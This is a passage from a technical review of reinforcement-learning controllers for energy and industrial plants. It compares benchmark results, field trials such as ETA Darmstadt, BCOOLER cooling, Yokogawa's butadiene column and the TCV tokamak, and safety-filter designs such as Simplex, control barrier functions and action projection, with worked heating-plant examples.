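The most varied of these suites appeared in July 2025. Salaorni, De Paola and colleagues (2025), in *Gym4ReaL*, provide six tasks with the Gymnasium interface and compare standard algorithms with simple rules:

| Task | Algorithm | Simple alternatives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing water from a dam | PPO | Constant release, or recent average demand | Higher return, fewer overflows |
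| Running a lift | Q-learning and a similar method, SARSA | Longest or shortest queue first | Shorter waiting times |
| Managing a home battery | PPO | Battery first, grid only, or half of each | Higher profit, but very variable |
| Picking small parts with a robot | PPO | Fixed grasp point, or random order | More successful picks |
| Trading euros and dollars | PPO and DQN | Always hold one position | No consistent gain, but less daily variation |
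| Pumping water to a town | DQN | One fixed pump, or the network's standard rules | Better supply with less overflow risk |

Separating training data from test data is an important improvement over the usual Gymnasium tasks. For the dam, PPO trained on 52 years of records from Lake Como and was tested on 13 other years, so a policy could not score well merely by memorising the weather. However, PPO trained for 200,000 steps, or 548 years of daily decisions, so it went through the same records about ten times.

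The water network is the benchmark most similar to the heating plant. It has two on/off pumps, and its standard rules start a pump when a tank runs low and stop it when the level is high, much like the boiler rule in the first section. DQN beat those rules, which is a stronger result than beating random actions. But none of the six comparisons includes model predictive control or a rule-based controller carefully tuned by an engineer. The results show that standard algorithms can learn these tasks, but they provide little evidence about whether an operator should replace a good existing controller.

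### Best runs and typical runs

Salaorni and colleagues list only one training seed for the dam, lift, battery and water tasks. Their error bars cover different test years or demand patterns, so they don't show how much results would vary between training runs. Results from the trading task, which used six seeds, suggest that the seed can matter a great deal. Three PPO runs with identical settings learned three clearly different trading strategies.

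Pendyala and colleagues measured the problem directly by training every algorithm with 15 seeds. These are the test scores of the best and the median policy, for two processing units and a decision every two minutes:

| Task | PPO, best | PPO, median | DQN, best | DQN, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 containers | 51.4 | 49.8 | 43.0 | 7.9 |
| 11 containers | 54.3 | 49.6 | 72.2 | 24.1 |

With 11 containers, DQN scores higher than PPO when researchers compare best runs, but PPO scores higher by a factor of two when they compare medians. Which comparison is relevant depends on where the policy is trained. An engineer who trains 15 policies in an accurate simulator will install the best one, so the best score matters. Training on the plant itself allows only one run, so the median matters more, because that run has an even chance of falling below it.

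### Learned controllers against a classical one

A stricter comparison comes from the University of Hertfordshire. Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani (2026), in *Deep reinforcement learning in applied control*, compared four learned controllers with linear quadratic integral control (LQI), a standard method that uses a linear model of the plant. LQI computes each command as a fixed weighted sum of the plant's states and the accumulated tracking error. It chooses the weights to minimise

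$$J = \int \left(x^\top Q x + u^\top R u\right) dt,$$

where *x* holds the states and the accumulated error, *u* is the command, and *Q* and *R* set the relative cost of error and effort. The learned controllers received the same information, and their reward was the negative of the same cost. They were PPO, two algorithms that always give the same command in the same state (DDPG and TD3), and TD-MPC2, which learns a model and plans with it.

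The four systems were a chemical reactor that first responds in the wrong direction, two masses joined by a spring, an underwater vehicle and a small quadrotor. Agyei and colleagues used up to 11 measures of speed, accuracy, effort and stability. Two of them give a fair picture of the simulated results. The squared error adds up over the run, and roughness is the total change in the command, so lower is better for both:

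| System | Squared error: LQI | Squared error: learned | Roughness: LQI | Roughness: learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor | 2.0 | 1.0–1.2 | 1.7 | 1.4–3.5 |
| Masses and spring | 6.0 | 7.1–8.6 | 45.9 | 10.9–22.4 |
| Underwater vehicle | 15.2 | 1.7–7.4 | 10.0 | 11.1–65.5 |
| Quadrotor | 0.8 | 1.2–2.3 | 6.9 | 4.0–7.4 |

LQI was more accurate on two systems and the learned controllers on two others. The learned controllers tracked the underwater vehicle's target much more closely, but all of them moved the rudder more roughly. On the spring, LQI was more accurate but less gentle than the learned controllers. Part of the difference comes from the weights *Q* and *R*, which Agyei and colleagues kept the same for every system so that LQI had no special tuning. An engineer could probably have made LQI faster on the reactor, or gentler on the spring, by changing those weights.

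LQI had a clearly larger gain margin than the learned controllers. Gain margin measures how much more strongly a plant can respond than expected before the control loop becomes unstable. For the masses and spring, LQI's margin was 21 decibels, a factor of about 11. The learned controllers had margins between 1.4 and 2.9 decibels, so a response 18 to 39 per cent stronger than expected could destabilise them. Gain margin is defined for linear controllers, so the figures for neural networks are approximate, but the gap is very large.

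The most striking result in favour of learning came from a harder test of the underwater vehicle. Agyei and colleagues limited the rudder's angle and speed, and added sensor noise, a sudden disturbance and a lag that the model didn't include. LQI went into growing oscillations, while all four learned controllers stayed stable without having trained for these conditions. The learned controllers still overshot the target by 20 to 58 per cent and took 18 to 25 seconds to settle. LQI failed because of windup, in which the accumulated error keeps growing while the rudder is at its limit and the controller later overcorrects. Engineers have standard ways to prevent this, but the LQI controller in the test didn't use them. Agyei and colleagues caution that the test doesn't show that the learned controllers are better than dedicated robust control methods.

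The main results also come from the best of five seeds. On the underwater vehicle, TD3 settled in 2.8 seconds in its best run and 3.5 on average, both faster than LQI's 6.6. During training, the controller became unstable in about 106 episodes with DDPG, 1,096 with PPO and 3,972 with TD-MPC2. LQI needs no trial runs because its weights come from the model. Agyei and colleagues conclude that learned controllers did not significantly outperform this simple kind of feedback on standard regulation tasks, and that their value probably lies in harder problems and higher-level decisions. The heating plant's supervisory controller makes higher-level decisions of this kind.

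### Is a realistic benchmark worth having?

Even a benchmark with realistic data is still a simulator, and a policy can exploit its errors. Its designers also choose which parts of reality to include. In Gym4ReaL, for example, the simulated lift can open its doors between floors, and the battery task uses Italian prices and one type of battery. Salaorni and colleagues warn that a strong score does not guarantee similar performance in deployment.

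The main argument for realistic benchmarks is that they expose failures quickly and without risk to a real plant. Gym4ReaL's water simulator is slow, taking 73 seconds to simulate a week, but one copy can still work through a million hourly decisions in about five days. A real network would take 114 years. Simulation also showed that PPO empties a sorting plant's containers too early, without endangering a real plant. If an algorithm performs worse than a naive rule in a simplified version of a plant, an engineer has little reason to try it on the real one without changes.

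A controller that does worse in simulation can do better on the real plant. In the quadrotor's simulator, LQI had the smallest overshoot, at 17 per cent, and PPO the largest, at 50 per cent. On the real aircraft, LQI had the largest, at 30 per cent, while PPO's was 24 per cent. Rejecting every controller with a simulated overshoot above 40 per cent would have ruled out PPO and TD-MPC2, which both overshot less than LQI in flight.

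## How learned controllers have performed on real plants

Lademann and colleagues report that their learned controller cut heating costs by 18 per cent in simulation, but on the real network at the ETA Research Factory in Darmstadt, costs were slightly higher than under the rules it replaced. Their simulator was wrong in the opposite direction from the quadrotor's. Other teams report savings on working plants. The weight those reports deserve depends on what the controller was allowed to do, what it was compared with, how long the trial lasted and who measured the result.

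### A saving that disappeared in Darmstadt

The factory's two combined heat and power units burn gas to make heat and electricity together. The electricity either replaces power the factory would otherwise buy or is sold to the grid, so the best time to run the units depends on the market price. The water should reach 70 °C during production and 55 °C in a second mode for the building. Lademann and colleagues chose this network because the weather hardly affects it, which makes it easier to test two controllers under the same conditions.

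The learned controller makes four choices every three minutes. The two heat and power units and the condensing boiler can each be off or run at one of two setpoints, and the storage can discharge, stand idle or charge. This gives $3^4 = 81$ joint actions, though the three-hour mask on the heat and power units can rule out some of them. The team trained the policy with PPO on simulated weeks, in a model that included the plant's local control logic. Over a two-day check, the calibrated model's total gas use differed from the measured total by 5 per cent, and its total electricity by 6 per cent.

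The simulated comparison covered 90 days and the real one three days:

| Measure | Simulation: rules | Simulation: learned | Plant: rules | Plant: learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (ct/kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Supply-temperature shortfall (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| CO₂ emissions (g/kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

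The shortfall is how far the water temperature at the top of the buffer tank fell below its target. On the plant, the learned controller did better only on emissions, by about 1 per cent. It was stable and kept the network running, but it supplied colder water at a higher cost.

The calibration check compared totals over two days, and errors in opposite directions cancel in a total. A model can therefore match total gas use and still get the temperature at the top of the tank wrong. Although the predicted saving was three times as large as the calibration error, that margin didn't guarantee that any of the saving would appear on the real plant.

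Lademann and colleagues attribute the controller's failure to exploit electricity prices to its lack of forecasts, its reward weights and its discount factor. But the controller had these faults in simulation too, along with odd behaviour such as leaving the second heat and power unit idle, and it still saved 18 per cent there. These problems show that a better policy was probably available, but they can't by themselves explain why this one did so much worse on the plant. The remaining explanations are a fault in the simulator or in the trial.

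The three-day trial was too short to cover a full week of demand, although the controller had trained on seven-day episodes to include weekly patterns. The team reproduced the same heat and electricity demand for both controllers but could not match their starting temperatures. Dividing cost by energy makes the runs easier to compare, but with so few days, a 4 per cent difference in cost may not show that one controller is better.

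The temperature shortfall is harder to dismiss. If the learned controller had started with a tank 20 K too cold and taken three hours to correct it, that would add $20 \times 3/72$, or about 0.8 K, to the reported figure, assuming the figure is a simple average over time. This would explain only part of the 2.4 K gap between the two controllers. The learned controller's figures also include any periods when the tank left its permitted range and the rule-based fallback took over, so they reflect the policy and the fallback together.

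Few plant trials come with their raw data, but other researchers can check some of these results. *Supplementary Material Real-World Benchmarking of Control Strategies in an Industrial Energy System* provides data from the factory's real and simulated experiments, including runs of model predictive control and of a market-based controller in which software agents bid against each other.

### Nine and thirteen per cent in commercial cooling

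The best-measured saving comes from two chiller plants, which cool water for large buildings. DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane ran the trials, which *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes in unusual detail. Every five minutes, the supervisory controller, BCOOLER, chose up to 12 settings, a mix of setpoints and on/off commands. The building's management system checked each command, could change it before it reached the equipment, and could return control to the existing rules.

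BCOOLER scores proposed actions with neural networks and has no policy network. For each action, the networks predict the plant's average power over a fixed period ahead and the highest or lowest value that each limited measurement will reach. At each decision, the software samples 100,000 permitted actions, discards those likely to break a limit and usually picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use. Because it only scores a finite list of candidates, a single action can include both switches and continuous settings.

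Several networks make each prediction, and their disagreement serves as a safety margin. For an upper limit $u$, the software keeps action *a* only if

$$\mu_c(a) + \alpha\,\sigma_c(a) \le u,$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average prediction, $\sigma_c$ is the standard deviation among the networks and $\alpha$ sets the degree of caution. On the heating plant, suppose the networks predict a peak tank temperature of 83.5 °C with a standard deviation of 1 °C. With $\alpha = 2$ the left-hand side is 85.5 °C, so the software rejects the action. Occasionally BCOOLER explores by favouring actions whose energy use the networks disagree about, but only among those that pass this test.

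The team had no accurate simulator. They started with less than a year of logs from the existing controller, a fixed set of rules that hardly ever varied many of its settings. The networks learned to predict energy use quite well from the weather and the load without using the actions, which made them useless for choosing an action. Ordinary accuracy scores did not reveal this, so the engineers wrote tests like those used for software. One such test raised a chiller's setpoint in the input by half a degree Fahrenheit and checked whether the predicted energy use changed as an expert would expect. Once BCOOLER was running, it produced about 300 new samples a day with more varied actions, and the team retrained it daily, favouring the new data.

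BCOOLER and Trane's rules controlled the plant at each site on alternate days for three months. Luo and colleagues discarded the first two hours after every handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. BCOOLER used 9 per cent less energy than the rules at a university campus and 13 per cent less at a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The rules were a fair baseline because the team had tuned them before the trial.

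Luo and colleagues also traced some of the saving to the condenser water, which carries heat away from the chillers. In certain conditions, BCOOLER cooled this water further than the rule-based controller did. The cooling towers then used more power, but the chillers saved more than that. This explanation makes the result more believable than a percentage alone would.

Both controllers sometimes broke the comfort limits, at similar rates, and the team loosened some limits that had been too tight for either to meet. The saving was largest in cool weather with a light load. On hot days the equipment runs close to full capacity, which leaves few decisions to improve. The trials took place between seasons, so the savings of 9 and 13 per cent are not estimates for a whole year.

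Alternating days would work less well on the heating plant, because its tank carries heat from one day to the next. If the 6,000-litre tank is 10 °C warmer at the end of the learned controller's day than at the start, the rules begin the next day with an extra 70 kWh of stored heat. For a building that draws 35 kW on average, that is 8 per cent of a day's heat, about as much as the saving at the campus. The engineer would have to measure the tank's temperature at every handover and correct for the difference, or alternate by the week.

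The result also took a lot of work. The engineers and building managers agreed on 59 limits on actions and 24 on measurements, and some combinations left no permitted action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes the evidence as two live field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. It also does not count Google's earlier data-centre cooling as reinforcement learning without a public primary source to establish that it was. Luo and colleagues call BCOOLER's core algorithm similar to the one used in the data centres, which supports Google's account, but the published details concern the two commercial sites.

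### A heat pump in an occupied house

The newest of these trials has no measured saving. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues, November 2026) describes a controller that ran a family's heating in Madrid from 24 March to 5 April. Five of the seven researchers work for Georg Fischer, which makes heating systems for buildings, and the team is developing the controller as a commercial product.

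Every half-hour, the policy set the temperature of the water leaving the heat pump, between 25 and 45 °C, and a valve position for each of seven heating zones. It was trained with an off-policy algorithm related to SAC that outputs only continuous numbers, so the installation rounded the valve numbers to open or closed. Such rounding can remove the information a learning algorithm needs about which way to adjust its outputs. It seems to have done little harm here, perhaps because a concrete floor smooths out the effect of a badly timed valve. In simulation, making decisions every five minutes hardly improved control. The team kept the half-hour interval to protect the compressor, since more frequent commands could have made it start more often.

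The policy trained in a simulated copy of the house and received no further training after installation, but it did not work in the house at the first attempt. Two of the measurements it had used in simulation were not available in the building, so the team removed them and retrained it. Outdoor humidity and sunshine differed from the weather file, so the team shifted the simulated values to match. The simulated indoor humidity was also wrong because the model left out steam from showers taken with the bathroom door open. Humidity was among the inputs that most influenced the policy, so the team added the steam and its spread into neighbouring rooms to the model.

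In the final trial, the water leaving the heat pump stayed around 34 °C. Manjavacas and colleagues report only brief comfort violations, all below 1 °C and in a single zone, but also say that rooms frequently approached or exceeded the upper limit. They attribute the warm rooms to the spring sun, because some kept warming after the valves had closed. This explanation is reasonable, since a heating controller cannot cool a room.

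No other controller ran in the house for comparison. Manjavacas and colleagues argue that a heated floor responds too slowly for quick switches between controllers, and that if each controller ran for longer, weather and occupancy would differ between the periods. They add that simulation had validated the savings over traditional controllers. But the simulated results they present compare four learning algorithms only with one another, not with an ordinary heating curve or PI loop. The trial shows that the policy could run an occupied house in mild weather, but a fixed heating curve might have done so just as well.

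Some of the difficulties had nothing to do with learning and did not exist in the simulated house. The relays that moved the valves used the family's Wi-Fi from inside a metal cabinet, and a lost connection could leave a valve in the wrong position until the next decision. The occupants sometimes changed the thermostat again because the floor had not yet responded to their last change.

*Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, the home trial with the coarse thermostat, used a better design for its comparison. The learned controller and an MPC controller each ran an occupied house in Indiana for a month. That is long enough for the previous controller's effects on the house to fade, though the weather is never quite the same in two different months.

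### Yokogawa and the butadiene column

Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, has gone furthest in bringing reinforcement learning to ordinary plant equipment. It developed its algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. According to Oil Review Middle East's *FKDPP algorithm received the highest honour in Japan Industrial Technology Awards*, the algorithm is meant to control operations that people ran by hand because existing methods could not automate them.

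The main trial took place at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, then part of JSR and now of ENEOS Materials. For 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, the controller set two valves on a column that distils butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. This was a lower level of control than in Darmstadt or the cooling trials, where the controllers changed setpoints. The plant kept its interlocks and safety instruments, and the production team could stop the AI and return to normal operation. The plant's official adoption of the controller was announced in March 2023, with a reported 40 per cent reduction in the steam needed to hold the liquid level compared with manual control.

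These details come from Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), a French news summary that AI agents wrote and no person read before publication, so they call for some caution. The 40 per cent figure covers the steam for one task on one column, not the plant's total steam use, and the comparison is with people adjusting valves by hand. An operator with other things to do will usually leave a generous margin, which any working automatic controller could reduce. Yokogawa argues that no conventional controller worked there. If so, manual control was the right baseline for that plant, but the figure doesn't show how much FKDPP would save where a good PID loop or MPC controller already runs.

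In November 2026 the technique became part of a standard product. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announces a new version of CENTUM, the company's main plant control system, with built-in AI functions, on sale from 19 November. According to Le Fil IA, the learned controller is a block in the same field controller that runs the PID loops, and operators watch it from their usual screens. It trains on a simulator, and the plant's owner evaluates the result before putting it into service. Yokogawa has installed more than 30,000 CENTUM systems since 1975, a figure that indicates the function's potential market rather than its current use.

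A larger installation is at Fadhili in Saudi Arabia, where several learned controllers work together on an Aramco unit that removes acid gases from natural gas. Yokogawa announced their commissioning in October 2025. Le Fil IA reports early figures of 10 to 15 per cent less steam and amine, the liquid that absorbs the gases, and about 5 per cent less electricity. A detailed evaluation was still to come.

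### Plasma control in Lausanne

In the best-known experiment on real equipment, a neural network controlled the plasma in the TCV tokamak, a nuclear fusion research machine in Lausanne. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. DeepMind carried out the work with the Swiss Plasma Center, which runs TCV, and Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*.

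The network set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second, a job engineers normally divide among several controllers. In each experiment, a conventional controller formed the plasma and then handed control to the network. The network held the plasma in a range of shapes, and in one experiment it kept two separate plasmas in the vessel at once.

The network was trained only in a simulator. Its developers used rewards and early terminations to keep it away from conditions they knew the simulator modelled poorly, because training tends to steer a controller towards a simulator's errors. It also helped that the physics was well established, as it is for a robot's rigid body. But a plasma in this machine lasts a few seconds at most, so the experiment could not test how the controller would cope with wear, sensor drift or a change of season. The experiment showed what a learned controller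 could do, but did not measure a saving over an existing one.

### What the trials have in common

Set side by side, the trials differ most in their baselines and their length:

| Trial | What the controller set | Baseline | Length | Source of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETA factory | On/off states, setpoints, storage | Existing rules | 3 days | University team that built it |
| Commercial cooling | Setpoints, on/off states | Tuned rules | 3 months per site, alternate days | Developers, including Trane |
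| House in Madrid | Water temperature, valves | None on site | 13 days | University and manufacturer |
| Butadiene column | Two valves | Manual control | 35 days, then adoption | Company announcements |
| TCV tokamak | Coil voltages | No measured contest | Seconds per experiment | Developers and the laboratory |

On the four slower plants, a wrong command causes damage gradually, so people or older software had time to step in. The cooling plants, the ETA factory and the butadiene column could also be run another way if the learned controller failed. Each project covered one well-understood part of a site, with specialists nearby. Su and colleagues find the same preference for low-risk settings in energy research generally, where real-world use is rare and mostly limited to settings such as buildings, while work on power grids stays largely in simulation.

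The Darmstadt controller also had nearly all of these features. It worked at the supervisory level on a slow plant, with a mask, a fallback and a research team present, but it saved nothing. Such precautions make a trial safe enough to run without making the controller better than the one it replaces.

How long a trial must last depends on how much ordinary days differ. Suppose that a heating plant's daily energy use, after correction for the weather, still varies with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 15 per cent, and that the days are independent. If each controller runs for *n* days, the standard error of the difference between them is

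$$\sigma\sqrt{2/n}.$$

With three days for each controller, the standard error of the measured saving is 12 per cent, so a real saving of 10 per cent could easily look like a loss. With 45 days each, as in three months of alternation, it is 3.2 per cent. For a saving of 5 per cent to equal two standard errors, each controller would need 72 days, and the whole trial would take 144 days, which is most of a heating season. The ETA team reduced the noise by reproducing the demand, so their three-day results are more precise than this calculation suggests, but few owners of occupied buildings can do the same.

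### Who reports, and what goes unreported

Nobody knows how many learned controllers have failed without being reported, because a company that tries one for a few weeks and switches it off has no duty to write about it and may not want to. Reports of any real trials are scarce. Moshari, Javanroodi and Nik (2026), in *Real-world deployment of model-free reinforcement learning for energy control*, observe that most studies rely on simulations or short trials, and Manjavacas and colleagues call commercial learned controllers for heating and cooling virtually non-existent.

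Selective reporting can make a controller with no effect appear to produce savings. If such a controller is tested in many trials, each with a standard error of 5 per cent, half will show a saving by chance. If only those trials are published, the average published saving will be 4 per cent. Short trials make this worse because their errors are larger. Savings of 9 and 13 per cent, each over three months, are harder to explain this way, especially with a physical reason for part of the improvement, but they may still be somewhat overstated.

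Commercial interest may also have influenced which results were reported. Among these five cases, companies with something to sell reported the savings, and a university team reported the loss. Five cases are too few to prove a pattern, and companies also have access to the plants where savings are possible. But their publicity often leaves out information an engineer would need. Yokogawa's *Discover the World's First Proven Use of Reinforcement Learning AI* credits ENEOS with the first successful use in real industrial plant operations, but asks for contact details before providing the full story. One of the cooling trials ran from July to November 2021, before the butadiene trial began, so the claim depends on whether a building's chiller plant counts as industrial. The algorithm has also won a Japanese prime minister's prize and an American chemical-industry award, but these prizes don't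 provide a baseline for judging its performance.

Adoption is stronger evidence than a prize because the plant's owner pays for the steam and suffers the consequences of a bad valve position. But an owner who has announced a success has reasons to stand by it. In the most convincing test, an outside body would choose the baseline and trial dates in advance, take the measurements, and publish the result whatever it was. None of the five had such an arrangement.

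The cooling trials are the most useful precedent for an engineer with a heating plant because their baseline was a tuned automatic controller. BCOOLER, the controller in those trials, learned from the plant itself and retrained every day, so its errors showed up in the next day's data. The Darmstadt policy learned only from a simulator and could not correct what it had learned there. This difference may explain why the two cooling sites succeeded and Darmstadt did not, but three sites that differed in many other ways cannot establish that. Lademann and colleagues also plan to try learning from plant data, offline, using the factory's own operating records.

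## Safety filters, fallback controllers and verification

The ETA factory's operating records cannot cover every situation, so a policy trained on them could still propose a bad command. Engineers guard against this by putting a separate component between the policy and the equipment to check every proposed action. This component has to work even if the policy has learned nothing useful.

### A trusted controller in reserve

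The Simplex architecture is a long-established design that uses two controllers and a monitor that switches between them. A high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe runs the plant most of the time, and a simpler controller serves as the fallback. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the design was originally meant for testing new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems and for updating control software during operation. A learned policy can serve as the high-performance controller.

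The backup should be a different kind of controller, because two copies of one network would share the same faults. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) gives this as the reason for pairing dissimilar controllers. The backup can also be much less capable, because Simplex does not require the two controllers to do the same job equally well (*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, 2026). On the heating plant, the fallback could be a rule that stops both boilers when the tank is hot and lights one when it is cool. Running on this rule all year would waste gas, but the rule only has to keep the plant within its limits until an engineer has dealt with the problem.

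The difficult part is the monitor's switching rule, because a late switch is useless. The monitor has to act while the plant is still in the recoverable set,

$$\mathcal{R} = \{\, s : \text{the fallback, starting from } s, \text{ keeps every limit from then on} \,\}.$$

### Why checking one step ahead fails

Suppose the building has stopped drawing heat, and boiler 1 warms the top of the tank by 0.9 K every three minutes. After the boiler stops, the hot water left inside it warms the tank by another 1.5 K. The tank is at 83.2 °C, the limit is 85 °C, and the policy proposes to keep the boiler running.

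| Decision at 83.2 °C | Tank when the boiler stops | Highest temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Stop now | 83.2 °C | 84.7 °C |
| Run for one more step | 84.1 °C | 85.6 °C |

A filter that checks only the next temperature predicts 84.1 °C and approves the action. Three minutes later, no safe action is left, because even stopping the boiler takes the tank to 85.6 °C and running it takes the tank higher. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, give the similar example of a car already going too fast to stop before an obstacle. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, note that some published safety layers also try to prevent a violation in the next time step but do not guarantee safety after it.

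The latest safe switching point follows from the leftover heat. A running boiler can stop at temperature *T* without breaking the limit only if

$$T + 1.5 \le 85, \qquad \text{so} \qquad T \le 83.5\ \text{°C}.$$

A PLC that checks the temperature every second can leave the boiler on until 83.5 °C. A filter that acts only at the three-minute decisions has to stop the boiler sooner, because the temperature rises 0.9 K before the next decision. It can allow another step only if $T + 0.9 \le 83.5$, which means at or below 82.6 °C. A fallback that took over at 85 °C, the upper end of the permitted range at the ETA factory, would act 1.5 K too late on this plant.

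The switching point also depends on what the fallback can do. If it can open a valve to the radiators and remove 0.5 K while the leftover heat arrives, the point rises to 84.0 °C. A minimum running time lowers it. If nothing may stop a boiler in its first ten steps, starting it will warm the tank by $10 \times 0.9 + 1.5 = 10.5$ K, so the boiler can start only when the tank is at or below 74.5 °C. That would leave much of the tank's capacity unused, which is another reason to rank the temperature limit above the running-time rule.

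For more complex systems, engineers usually compute an approximation of the recoverable set. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, use a linear fallback and define the safety margin as

$$\Delta(s) = 1 - s^\top P s,$$

where *s* is the deviation from the target state. They calculate the matrix *P* from a model so that the margin cannot fall below zero while the fallback is in control. The states with a positive margin form an ellipsoid, and the monitor switches a little inside its edge, at $\Delta_{\min}$. Raising $\Delta_{\min}$ makes the monitor intervene earlier. Another option is to predict the plant's possible future states afresh at each decision, if the computer is fast enough.

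### Control barrier functions and the nearest safe action

A control barrier function expresses a safe set as a formula that software can check at every step. It is a function $h(s)$ that is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside it. In discrete time, every state in the set must also have at least one permitted action that leads to a next state $s'$ with

$$h(s') \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(s), \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1.$$

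If the controller takes only such actions, *h* is at least $(1-\alpha)^t h(s_0)$ after *t* steps, so it never becomes negative. $\alpha$ sets how fast the plant may approach the edge. At $\alpha = 1$ the plant may use up the whole remaining margin in one step, and at $\alpha = 0.5$ at most half.

A suitable function for the tank's upper limit is

$$h(s) = 85 - T - q,$$

where *q* is the warming still to come from heat left in the boiler. While the boiler runs, *q* is 1.5 K. After it stops, *T* rises by as much as *q* falls, so *h* stays the same. Stopping the boiler therefore always satisfies the condition, provided that *h* was not already negative.

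Now suppose the burner can vary its output, and a fraction *u* of full power warms the tank by $0.9u$ per step. At 83.2 °C, *h* is 0.3, so the condition becomes $0.9u \le 0.3\alpha$. The burner may run at up to 33 per cent of full power with $\alpha = 1$, or 17 per cent with $\alpha = 0.5$.

If the policy proposes 80 per cent, the filter has to choose something else. Action projection picks the safe action closest to the proposal:

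$$\Phi(s,a) = \arg\min_{\tilde a}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \tilde a - a \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(s') \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(s),$$

where $s'$ is now the state that follows $\tilde a$. With $\alpha = 1$ the answer is 33 per cent. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, assume that the safe actions form a convex set, one in which any mixture of two safe actions is also safe. The nearest safe action is then unique.

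That assumption does not hold for on/off switches. If the policy proposes running both boilers but only one may run, "boiler 1 only" and "boiler 2 only" can be equally close to the proposal. With two boilers, the software can find the best setpoints for each of the four on/off combinations and compare the results. The engineer still has to decide how many degrees of setpoint change count as much as flipping a switch.

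Solving this problem at every step can take too long on machines with many actuators. *FAITH* (2026) trains a network to approximate the solution, using a penalty on unsafe outputs that increases during training. It estimates safety with a learned critic, so its guarantee holds only up to the errors of the networks. On a plant with three minutes per decision, solving the problem exactly makes more sense.

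### Replacement, projection and prediction

Simplex replaces the whole action, whereas projection changes it as little as possible. A predictive filter instead looks for a complete plan that begins close to the proposed action *a* and ends somewhere safe. Its simplest form is

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{H-1}} \lVert u_0 - a \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{i+1} = f(x_i,u_i), \quad x_i \in X, \quad x_H \in X_{\text{term}},$$

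with every $u_i$ also within its own limits. Here *X* contains the states within the operating limits, and $X_{\text{term}}$ is a smaller set in which a simple controller can keep the plant indefinitely. The filter applies $u_0$ and repeats the calculation at the next step, much like MPC. Nobody has to work out the whole recoverable set in advance, but each decision takes more computing.

A version that needs less computation simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback, and rejects the action if a limit is broken in the simulation. The table above shows this calculation, with the temperature rising from 83.2 to 84.1 and then 85.6 °C.

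Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues allow for an imperfect model by predicting a set of possible states instead of just one. Suppose the leftover heat takes two steps to arrive, and each step's prediction may be wrong by 0.1 K. The filter has to predict three steps ahead, so the error can reach 0.3 K. This lowers the highest temperature at which the filter approves another step from 82.6 to 82.3 °C.

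Cao and colleagues compared replacement and projection while a SAC policy was learning. Their own method blends the policy's action with the fallback's:

$$\tilde a = (1-\lambda)\,a_{\text{policy}} + \lambda\,a_{\text{safe}}.$$

The weight $\lambda$ is zero well inside the safe set and rises to one at its edge, where the fallback takes over completely. If the policy proposes a setpoint of 78 °C and the fallback 60 °C, a weight of 0.5 gives 69 °C. The random variation in the policy's actions also shrinks as $\lambda$ rises, so the policy explores less near the limit. These are the average results of five runs:

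| Task | Replacement: return | Violations | Projection: return | Violations | Blending: return | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 385 | 0 | 448 | 44 | 478 | 0 |
| Blood glucose | −124 | 0 | −143 | 13 | −131 | 0 |
| Quadrotor | 18 | 50 | 132 | 877 | 741 | 0 |
| Four-legged robot | 1,881 | 0.2 | 13 | 17,502 | 2,015 | 0 |

Replacement was much safer than projection here, though its reward on the quadrotor was low. Projection's thousands of violations probably reflect how hard it is to construct a valid barrier function for a complex robot, since a valid one with an accurate model would not allow so many. Cao and colleagues also ran the blending method on a real cart-pole, where a Raspberry Pi computed the actions 50 times a second and the policy improved while remaining safe. Blending is limited on the heating plant because a boiler can only be on or off.

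### Training with the filter in place

The simplest way to use a filter is to add it after training, which works with any existing policy. But such a policy has never experienced the filter's corrections. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues added a filter to a small drone's policy that had been trained without one, and the drone tracked its path poorly. Training with the filter made the flight smoother and more accurate. Across their experiments, in simulation and on the real drone, it also reduced the experience needed and eliminated constraint violations during training.

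They made three changes to training. Every action passes through the filter before it reaches the plant. Each episode starts in a state from which the filter can find a safe plan, which rules out, for example, a tank at 84.5 °C with a boiler running. The reward also includes a penalty for corrections:

$$r' = r - \beta\,\lVert a_{\text{proposed}} - a_{\text{safe}} \rVert^2.$$

This penalty applies before any limit is broken and grows with the size of the correction. For PPO and similar algorithms, the software has to store the proposed action with the reward, because the update depends on the policy's probability of choosing that action.

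The penalty also helps with a problem that Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing. At 83.2 °C, the filter reduces proposals of 40, 80 and 100 per cent burner power to 33 per cent, so all three earn the same reward. The critic then values them equally, and the policy gets no signal to move towards the safe range unless the correction is penalised.

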